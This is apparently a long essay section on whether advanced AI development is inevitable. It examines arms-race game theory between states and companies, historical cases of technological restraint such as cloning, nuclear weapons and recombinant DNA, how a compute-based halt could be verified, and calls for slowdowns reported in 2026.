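It can also be hard to tell whether two results are independent. In September 2026, OpenAI and a pair of mathematicians produced overlapping results about the equations of fluid flow. According to Gizmodo, the pair had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and one of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said that OpenAI's approach sounded suspiciously like theirs. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the company had used the pair's prompt or proofs, and Scientific American (2026) noted that it is hard to trace where AI's mathematical ideas come from. As more researchers put the same questions to the same few models, such overlaps will become more common, but each one will be weaker evidence that the discovery was bound to happen.

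### Capability, timing and form

People who say that AI's path is fixed may mean that somebody will eventually have the capability, that it will come at about a certain time, or that it will take a certain form. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim about capability has the most support. People in different parts of the world independently developed farming and writing, and people who keep searching tend to find what earlier searchers missed. If AGI is possible and many people go on trying to build it, somebody will very probably succeed. But the development premise is mostly the claim that people will go on trying, and the history of invention can't guarantee that.

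Timing is much less fixed. Barnett and colleagues use Nvidia's revenue to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The lag was short, but people had also chosen to pay for the chips. Drago lists other choices that sped up AI development. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it could have kept it secret. Donors gave OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though most people inside the company did not expect it to succeed.

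Drago says such choices brought AGI decades closer, citing a tenfold fall since 2020 in experts' estimates of the time remaining. That fall shows that progress surprised the experts, but not how long AGI would otherwise have taken, because somebody else might have made similar choices soon afterwards. A rough calculation suggests a smaller effect. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the computing power can match today's results in about two years, and one with a hundredth in about four. With less money in the field, algorithms would improve more slowly and the delay would be longer. Even a few years could matter a great deal to people trying to make the systems safe.

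The claim about form is the weakest. Barnett and colleagues compare technology to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately and both have a cornea, a lens, an iris and a retina. But sight has evolved many times, in several designs. Drago points out that spiders have eight eyes, and that insects have compound eyes with thousands of tiny lenses. Even vertebrate and octopus eyes differ, since only vertebrate eyes have a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina.

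For AI, the dispute over form is about whether developers must build systems that replace workers. Drago thinks they could instead build systems that assist people, or narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He compares these to solar power, which governments subsidised before it could compete and which became cheaper as manufacturers made more panels. He admits he can't guarantee this approach will work, and he worries that the market for assistive systems will shrink once enough people have lost their incomes to automation.

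His plan has a further problem if the assistant is an AGI, because it could then do whole jobs, and its owner could remove the human worker without inventing anything new. Developers therefore have the most freedom to choose what form AI takes while they are still deciding whether to build general systems. How much of that freedom a company can use without losing out depends on what its rivals are building.

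## Does competition force companies and states to build it?

Rivalry might give people a reason to keep trying to build AGI, even though the history of invention can't show that they will. The usual version of this argument is "if we don't build it, they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a critical post from August 2026 on the LessWrong forum, notes that "they" can be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or, above all, China. On this view, everyone might like to stop, but stopping alone would be too risky.

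### Rivalry and selection

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a general version of this argument in 2015. He argued that a new technology only makes new ways of living possible, and any group can ignore it. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. In his view, the societies that survive and spread over time are the ones that use powerful technologies, whether or not anyone wanted this. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he called this pressure "military–economic competition".

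Dafoe thinks this helps explain why scholars disagree about determinism. Those who study individual decisions see people acting on ideas and plans, while those who study centuries see trends that nobody chose. In his analogy, someone who studies ripples on water explains them by wind and thrown stones, and may wrongly dismiss a colleague who says the moon causes tides.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century its rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and in his account the country lost the technology. Some historians think this overstates the loss, because Japanese lords kept guns throughout. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon and said he would come back with more. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from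 the West.

Statistical evidence also suggests that rivalry spreads technology. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, reports that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is more widely distributed among states, and that changes in the distribution of power come before changes in adoption.

Japan's experience is good evidence that a country can't refuse a powerful technology forever once armed outsiders have it. But Perry already had steamships, whereas nobody has AGI. If every country able to build it held back, none would face a rival that had it. Dafoe could answer that people anticipate competition, so governments may race because they foresee what a rival could do with AGI. But they can also foresee losing control of it, in which case it may give them no advantage at all.

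Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal. He also addresses the objection that calling AGI inevitable takes away people's sense that they can choose something else. He replies that people who want to change history need a realistic view of the obstacles they will face, so that they can direct their efforts where the results will last.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

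Whether a rational government has to race depends on what it stands to gain and lose. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between steady development and accelerated development, which neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance of being first falls from a half to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

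For illustration, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = ¼. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by a quarter, which is worth ¼ × (10 − 2) = 2. If c is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with our country's first in each cell:

| | Rival stays steady | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We stay steady | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| We accelerate | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get a payoff of 5, although both would have got 6 if neither had accelerated.

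If c is 4, the payoffs change:

| | Rival stays steady | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We stay steady | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| We accelerate | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If each country expects the other to stay steady, neither has a reason to accelerate. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (½ − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is less.

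In both cases, therefore, "If we don't, they will" is a good reason to race if it is true. But in a trust dilemma, it may stop being true once each side has good evidence that the other is holding back.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat can keep both from accelerating even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both earn more in the meantime by developing steadily than they would if both accelerated. As AGI comes closer, the countries have fewer future returns to lose, so the threat weakens and cooperation may be hardest to sustain when it matters most. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies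 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

All this assumes that being first is valuable. Abraham and colleagues note that the second country might benefit from the first one's work, and if B were larger than A, countries would have little reason to hurry.

### Racing to the precipice, and the Manhattan trap

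Many later models build on "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Teams take greater risks when they are closely matched and when they would hate to see a rival win. Knowing more about each other's progress can also increase the danger, since a team that learns it is slightly behind can cut corners to catch up.

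*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. A race would also make the builders more likely to lose control of the superintelligence, and would threaten liberal democracy, since whoever controlled it at home might escape every check on their power. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better strategy.

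Their argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions. Someone could escape it by denying that superintelligence would be decisive, but would then have less reason to race. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding takes roughly this position. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book, he expects the balance between the United States and China to depend on how well each spreads AI through its economy over many decades.

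The danger of a preventive attack is harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. The paper adds that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

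### How bad must losing control be?

In May 2026 a group of philosophers and AI researchers calculated when racing stops being worthwhile. In the model that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, propose, two states each choose to race or to pause. The result depends on five quantities:

- **The capability gap, Δ.** This is the leading state's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero when the two are level.
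- **The winner's advantage, W.** Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 1 − W. If W = 1, the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control, C.** Both states suffer this cost, whichever one built the AI. If C = 4, losing control is four times as bad as winning safely is good.
- **The safety level, s.** This is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
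- **Uncertainty, σ.** The smaller this is, the more surely the more capable state wins.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treated a disaster as no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues let C be greater than 1, because extinction could be far worse than defeat. They base the 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. They call the figure an evidence-based estimate, though the evidence is opinion, and they acknowledge that the surveys are subject to significant uncertainty.

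If both states do the same thing, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost equal to an extra 1 − s of capability. For level states with σ = 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If s is a state's own safety level and r its rival's, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

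The first bracket is the value of winning, less the risk of disaster. The second is the value of losing, less the risk that the rival loses control. For two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives these payoffs:

| What a state and its rival do | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
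| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 4, each state should do what it expects the other to do, so they face a trust dilemma. At C = 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, because a state that wins after pausing avoids the disaster.

The changes happen at two thresholds. Let L be a state's chance of losing if both do the same thing, and let k = (1 − s)/σ, where s is now the safety level of a race, 0.85. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

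C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−k)) × L − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^k − 1) × L − 1.

For level states, L is ½ and both have the same thresholds:

| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize: W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty: σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Less dangerous race: s = 0.95 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

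Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. A smaller prize makes pausing easier, so if Ding is right that AI will change the balance of power slowly, the case for racing is weaker. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. In the last row, the upper threshold falls even though the lower one rises, because the model uses the same number for the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so a safer race is also a slower one.

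Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** both pausing and both racing are stable, and each state does what it expects of the other.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion happens only when one state is ahead. Suppose Δ = 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The leader then has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. By the formulas above, both race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses but the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

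In a well-known argument for racing, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it for safety work. The model partly supports him, because pausing makes sense for a clear leader at a much lower C than for a state level with its rival. But the United States would have to race to get that lead. Rendall and colleagues also object that he assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead.

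### Pausing is not the same as stopping

When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still wins. Two evenly matched states each have a 50% chance of a safe win, which is why pausing together is worth 0.5 to each. "Pausing" therefore means building superintelligence carefully, although Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium. Abraham and colleagues also assume that one of the two countries is certain to build AGI. These models can be used to test whether rivals are bound to race, but not whether anyone is bound to build advanced AI, because they assume that someone will.

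A rough variation shows what difference this makes. Suppose that a state that pauses builds nothing, that a state that races alone is sure to win, and that each state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, with W = 1 and the 15% risk unchanged. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so each state should keep to a mutual halt if C is above about 2.3. But if the rival is racing, staying out is worth −0.15C and joining in is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. Joining in is then better however large C is, because a state that stays out gives up its chance of winning without making the world any safer.

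On these assumptions, fear of disaster can keep a real moratorium going but can't make either state stop alone. If a second racer made the race more dangerous, a high enough C would be a reason to stay out even while the other state raced. Without that added danger, each state needs good evidence that the other has stopped, so how strongly competition supports the development premise depends largely on treaties and ways of checking them.

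Limiting the choice to two options is also a simplification. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should concentrate on withstanding whatever AI-enabled attacks a rival might develop, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

### Are the United States and China racing?

American officials often describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

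The government's actions are less consistent. It has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first superintelligence would determine who rules the world would probably not let its main rival buy chips that could help build one.

The evidence that China is racing is weaker. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Some of those people may believe it, but technology companies also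 have an interest in spreading it. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

Some evidence supports the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan, but a government could take it over. A secret state programme would also leave few public traces.

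If China is not racing, the claim that it will build superintelligence if America doesn't is weaker in the short run. The claim could still prove true eventually, since Chinese companies could continue at their own pace. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

### What companies spend, and why

Companies are competing. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, up from the roughly $410 billion Tom's Hardware reported for the same four companies in 2025. Abraham and colleagues note that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

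The spending is strong evidence that companies expect AI to be profitable, but it doesn't show that rivalry forces them to build AGI. Much of the money goes on data centres that also serve today's customers, and a company with no competitors might still want to automate work if it could charge for doing so. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Companies would still have this profit motive if states stopped competing.

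Unlike states, companies have a government above them. If no company can risk being careful alone, a law can require all of them to be careful. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes control this kind of race within a country, but that doing so between countries is much harder. The argument about China therefore matters a great deal to the argument about companies, because a government that would otherwise restrain its companies may not do so for fear of falling behind other countries.

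### When leaders misjudge the risk

A government acts on its own estimate of C, which may be wrong. Suppose C is really 20 but the leaders of two evenly matched states believe it is 1. Both will race, although each would do better to pause even if the other raced. So even if restraint is provably rational, we shouldn't expect it unless leaders see the danger.

Roussel and colleagues think that people and governments are increasingly worried about the risks of advanced AI. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Later that year 28 countries signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to study AI safety. In polling for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence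 until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

Most of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, or governments that have since changed. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because it is still theoretical and nobody has experience with it. They find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether such a system would be aligned. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections make the problem worse, because a party that must win votes within four years may not choose what is best for the country over twenty years.

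Leaders can also overestimate the prize. Rendall and colleagues compare the present lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Even leaders who understand the danger might accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

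These mistakes make it more likely that somebody will build superintelligence, so they support the development premise as a forecast. They don't support fatalism, because leaders can change their minds. But persuading only one side may not be enough. Suppose the two states are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and one government puts C at 10 while the other puts it at 1. The worried government pauses, and the other races and has an 82% chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is then about 12%, only slightly lower than the 15% risk if both had raced.

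## Have societies ever held back a technology worth having?

Competition gives people reasons to build powerful technologies, but societies have sometimes declined to build them. If any of those technologies would have been profitable, the development premise does not always hold. How much those cases weaken the premise depends on how closely they resemble AI.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that societies commonly choose to hold back valuable technologies. For example, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although some 300,000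 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. This delay shows that a huge need can go unmet for years after the key discovery, though it isn't a case of restraint, because nobody decided to hold penicillin back.

### Lists of untaken paths

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers look for cases in which somebody could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger has studied three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for what people gave up:

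- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the covid-19 pandemic.
- Nuclear power could have saved $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in countries that restricted it.

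AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes this restraint mainly to social norms, especially where regulators enforce them. People blame regulators for approving something harmful but not for blocking something good. Scientists can also keep a subject off limits, at least for a time. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

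The sums overstate the incentive, because no single actor could have collected them. Pfizer could not have charged the world for ending the pandemic a month sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, and expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has gathered a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases. He describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

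Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones that nobody built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, which is sometimes true. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries were also poor. He acknowledges that motives are often hard to establish and that many of his cases still need investigation. A few well-documented cases are therefore more useful than a long list of uncertain ones.

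### Six cases

Human cloning has looked feasible since 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries have banned it, and no one has credibly reported a cloned child. Countries have given up little so far by banning it, because a clone would take as long to grow up as anyone else and would not necessarily be more capable than the original.

Editing the genes of embryos could prevent some inherited diseases, and the changes would pass to later generations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Journalist Garrison Lovely's Guardian essay *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) describes him as the only scientist to have genetically engineered humans. The prison sentence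 probably deterred others, but the authorities acted only after the twins had been born.

The record on biological weapons is worse. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972, but it provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it that year and then secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

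Nuclear weapons spread much less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, international inspections, American protection of allies and threats of sanctions all helped limit the spread. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that countries undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Lovely notes that the world's stock of warheads is also less than a fifth of its 1986 peak.

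Many countries have also restricted nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. In the United States, safety rules made plants ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts. Companies built fewer plants, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. But France kept building them, so the restraint was national rather than global.

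The shortest halt was in research on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments until they understood the risks, and researchers complied. About seven months later, in February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the halt with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health then developed these rules into conditions for its funding. Biologists later founded an industry based on the technique.

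| Technology | Advantage | Substitutes | Capable actors | Detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small, after decades | Ordinary reproduction | Many laboratories | Hard | No known case since 1997 |
| Heritable gene editing | Uncertain, after decades | Embryo screening, for many diseases | Many laboratories | Hard | One scientist broke the ban, in 2018 |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Dozens of states | Very hard | Soviet breach of about 20 years |
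| Nuclear weapons | Very large, within years | An ally's protection, for some states | Dozens of states | Fairly easy | Nine states have them |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, over decades | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity | Dozens of states | Easy | Decades of restraint in some countries |
| Recombinant DNA | Large, within about a decade | Few | Many laboratories | Hard | Halt of about seven months |
| AGI | Possibly overwhelming, within years | Narrower AI, for some uses | A few companies in two countries, for now | Easy for large data centres, hard for algorithms | Undecided |

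AI also differs from most of these technologies in that companies can sell each new model on the way to AGI, which the table doesn't show. A half-finished nuclear aircraft, by contrast, is worthless. Maas notes that it was easier to abandon a technology when development was long, the payoff uncertain and nothing along the way profitable.

### The substitutes objection

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize expect restraint to work where a technology has substitutes or pays off slowly, as with nuclear power and cloning. Several rows of the table fit that pattern. Barnett and colleagues argue that the proper test is a technology with capabilities nothing else can provide. Their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

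But most of the countries that considered nuclear weapons do not have them. If nine of 31 to 38 programmes led to today's arsenals, 71% to 76% did not. Barnett and colleagues could answer that some of these countries had a substitute, because the United States promised to defend them. Those cases would then fit the rule, but the rule would be less discouraging, since governments created the substitute on purpose. They might do something similar with AI. Lovely suggests treaties that share the benefits of advanced systems widely, so that a country could gain from them without building its own.

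Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging precedent for preventing an invention. Non-proliferation limited the number of countries with the bomb, but only after several had built it. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with how much people built, while a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, restraint that only limited how many countries built such a system, as non-proliferation did with the bomb, would still fail.

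It is less clear that the first atomic bomb had to be built when it was. Lovely notes that the United States built it partly because it mistakenly believed Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who is unsure when, or even whether, anyone would have built one if the Americans had not done so during the war. Other historians may think the delay would have been shorter, since physicists in several countries understood the principle, but turning it into a weapon took an enormous wartime programme.

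Barnett and colleagues give other examples of failed restrictions. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread over the internet in the 1990s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the same encryption rules as a precedent for restricting research, because they limited private development and use until 1996. The two readings are compatible, since the rules worked for a while and then failed once anyone could copy the software.

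None of the six cases shows every capable actor giving up something quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable. The cases are therefore consistent with the reply, but they give it little support because only nuclear weapons clearly meet its conditions. The reply also assumes that AGI would benefit whoever built it. Grace argues that there is no economic pressure to build a machine that its makers expect to ruin them. AI Impacts collected cases in which the harm fell on other people, but a superintelligence that escaped control would harm its builders too. That gives them a selfish reason to hold back, but only if they believe in the danger.

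### Few builders now, perhaps many later

AI might be easier to contain than nuclear weapons because so few people can build the best systems. Borretti remarks that even North Korea managed to build a bomb, while the whole of Europe is irrelevant to the AI race. The hardware is concentrated too. According to Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Barnett of Mechanize.)

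The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose argument about human disempowerment by 2100 appeared earlier, expects this concentration to end as algorithms spread and computing becomes cheap. He and Borretti can both be right, because Borretti describes who can build the most advanced system at a given time, while Dung describes who can eventually build a system of a given ability. Two companies may stay ahead for decades while hundreds of others reach the level that first posed a danger.

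How soon that could happen is very uncertain. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a single chip could be enough after about ten and a half years at the slower rate, or less than three at the faster rate. Progress would probably slow if governments stopped large experiments, and there may be limits to how far the required computation can fall. But a treaty that controlled only chips would have to cover ever smaller clusters.

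Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years. He doubts that a pause could last for decades, because the equipment needed for research on algorithms is far less visible than the equipment needed for training. Monitoring that research closely enough would also require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

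Governments would lose much of this leverage if they didn't act before somebody trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. The best openly available models are about one terabyte in size, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Peter Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model would be far easier than containing it afterwards. Since nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous, he wants governments to prepare early.

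### Checking that nobody cheats

Peter Barnett describes how a halt might work:

1. Governments ban training runs above a certain amount of computation.
2. They move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. They track new chips from the factory, so that none goes to a secret site.
4. Monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses the chips for banned training.
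5. Governments restrict research that would make the computing limit ineffective, such as research into more efficient training.
6. Each country lets others verify that it is complying.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes letting people keep using existing AI that is not already dangerous, but banning research into ways of making chips that nobody could track.

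Some of these measures are much closer to working than others. Governments could track new chips while so few factories make them, though finding all the chips already sold would be harder. Equipment that distinguishes training from ordinary use exists only as prototypes and demonstrations, and it would have to withstand attack by a hostile state. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Inspectors could check on research by interviewing the fairly small number of people able to advance the field, but countries may refuse to open secret military programmes.

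If nothing else worked, rivals could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, though they would lose the AI they already use. The START treaties offer some precedent for such intrusive inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The biological weapons treaty, however, did not give anyone the power to carry out inspections like these.

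Carlsmith also raises the problem of how to end a pause safely. Within one country, a company could show a regulator its evidence that a new system was safe, but an international regulator might employ people who would pass the company's secrets to a rival government. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leader would lose its advantage. They could also refuse all further development, but Carlsmith thinks fewer countries would agree to that.

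Fairness matters as well. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a lesson scholars have drawn for AI: a rival will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The United States would face this difficulty if it proposed to freeze AI development while American companies were ahead.

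### Attempts to slow AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In the institute's polling, only 5% of Americans supported fast, unregulated development. Lovely writes that large majorities have opposed superhuman AI in the few polls on the question. The polls suggest that voters would accept restraint, but they don't show that voters would put it ahead of jobs or prices.

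In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a more limited request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said the world lacked the tools to do this.

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Parekh also reports that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. If so, a government has already shown it can stop a leading company from selling its models, although that is much easier than stopping research.

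On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to his September appeal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

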